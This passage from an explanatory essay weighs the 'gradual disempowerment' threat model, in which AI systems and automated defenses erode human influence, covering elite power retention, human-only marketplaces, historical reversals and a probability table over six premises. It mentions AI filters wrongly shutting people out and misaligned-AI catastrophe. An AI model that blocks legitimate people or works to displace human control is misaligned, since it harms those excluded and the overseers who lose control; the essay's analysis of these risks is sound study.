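Most people could lose their influence while a few kept theirs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this is much more plausible than everyone losing power, because the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies probably wouldn't let themselves lose it. If their AI systems were truthful, the systems would warn them, and the group would be small enough to agree on a response. The post's rough guess is that universal disempowerment by well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

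Defenders of the gradual account reply that people can keep a title after losing the power that went with it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends the money. Critics answer that kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and later kings knew what could happen if they resisted.

This dispute matters a great deal to presidents and chief executives but less to Ines, who would have no more influence over a marketplace run by one all-powerful owner than over one run by machines. Premise 6 could therefore be true for almost everyone even if a small elite stayed in charge.

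The same post argues that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. This is a fair objection to treating every handover as a loss. Duvenaud answers that people should keep enough control to decide for themselves what kind of future they want. They could then hand over a decision and take it back if they had misjudged the AI.

### Separate human markets and spaces

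People could also set up places of their own. Ines and other printers might run a marketplace that admits only verified people and buy what they can from one another. This could preserve much of what they value, including the conversations. They would still need cotton, electricity and somewhere to live, and would have to buy most of that from the wider economy.

Duvenaud imagines a family or small community living on an acre of land while the machine economy grows around it. Suppose the acre could earn $5,000 a year as part of a data center. A family with an income of $60,000 could easily pay that in rent. If the machine economy grew until the acre could earn $500,000 a year, the family would have to leave unless it owned the land. Even owners might face a tax based on the land's value, or neighbors who thought it selfish to use such valuable land for so few people.

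He admits that he has no decisive argument against people keeping a small income and some land forever. The machine economy might be so rich that supporting people would cost almost nothing. Separate spaces therefore seem workable while land and energy are cheap. After that, these spaces would depend on whether the state still protected the people in them.

### Which losses people have reversed

Curl reopened to vulnerability reports, Clarkesworld reopened to stories, and the Social Security Administration relaxed its in-person identity rule after protests. In each case, the people who had imposed the restriction still needed the people it shut out, as researchers, writers or voters.

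Wages have taken much longer to recover. Irwin and colleagues point to Engels' Pause, a period from about 1790 to 1830 when output per worker in Britain rose quickly but real wages stagnated. Workers eventually found jobs in the factories that had replaced their old trades. But a weaver who was 20 when the pause began would have been 60 when it ended, so a historically temporary loss could last someone's whole working life. The recovery also depended on factories needing workers, which AI might change.

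Some arrangements last because so much else comes to depend on them. Before the Civil War, American railroads used more than 20 incompatible track widths. Jedlička notes that the Union's victory helped make one width the standard, after which it became costly to build anything else. Similarly, if banks, shops and forums all built their systems around an identity check introduced during a wave of fraud, they might keep it long after the fraud had died down.

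Lost skills are also hard to replace. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates institutions that gradually lose the ability to challenge AI decisions. In the model, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. These estimates are very weak evidence because they come from the model's equations, not from observing real institutions. The worry is still reasonable, since a court that hasn't trained a judge in 20 years couldn't quickly replace its software with human judges.

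Variety makes recovery easier. Chin and colleagues observe that humanity has been resilient because its many parts tend to fail in different ways. If one forum's filter wrongly rejects Ines, she can try another forum, but if every forum buys the same filter, one mistake can shut her out of them all. People would also have no forum left where they could see that a different approach works better.

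### What the six premises add up to

An argument with many uncertain premises can be much weaker than any one of them. If each of the six premises has an 80% chance of being true, regardless of whether the others are true, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

But the six premises aren't independent. Cheap attacks make automated defense more likely, and automated defense makes wrongful blocks more likely. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It would be 80% if all six were true in the same 80% of possible futures and false in the rest. It would be 0% if five of them each failed in a different fifth of possible futures, because every future would then have at least one false premise.

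Some of the connections between the premises lower their combined probability. More capable AI makes attacks easier, which supports premise 1, but it could also give people better delegates, which counts against premise 5. Visible losses might also provoke the resistance that Jedlička expects, making premise 6 less likely.

The premises don't form a single chain, either, because premise 4 can be true even if the first three are false. The next table shows how much this matters, keeping the 80% figure and assuming the premises are independent.

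| What happens | Premises it needs | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Defenses shut people out | 1, 2 and 3 | 51% |
| Machines outcompete people | 4 | 80% |
| At least one of these | 1 to 3, or 4 | 90% |
| At least one, and AI helpers don't make up for it | The same, plus 5 | 72% |
| At least one, AI helpers don't make up for it, and the losses spread | The same, plus 5 and 6 | 58% |
| Every premise is true | All six | 26% |

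None of these figures is a forecast. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the same list of factors for every kind of AI risk, and say each step needs its own evidence. There is less evidence for premise 6 than for cheap attacks or wrongful blocks, because nobody has yet observed a whole society losing influence in this way. *Gradual disempowerment*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, calls the likelihood of such scenarios very uncertain. Duvenaud estimates a 70% to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, though that figure isn't limited to the losses described here.

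If premise 6 had only a 20% chance and the others stayed at 80%, the chance that every premise is true would fall to about 7%. The chance of an uncorrected loss that spreads would be about 14%. Even then, the loss might not be permanent, because under premise 6 it would only be hard to reverse. But the chance of some loss that AI helpers don't make up for would still be 72%, since that doesn't depend on premise 6.
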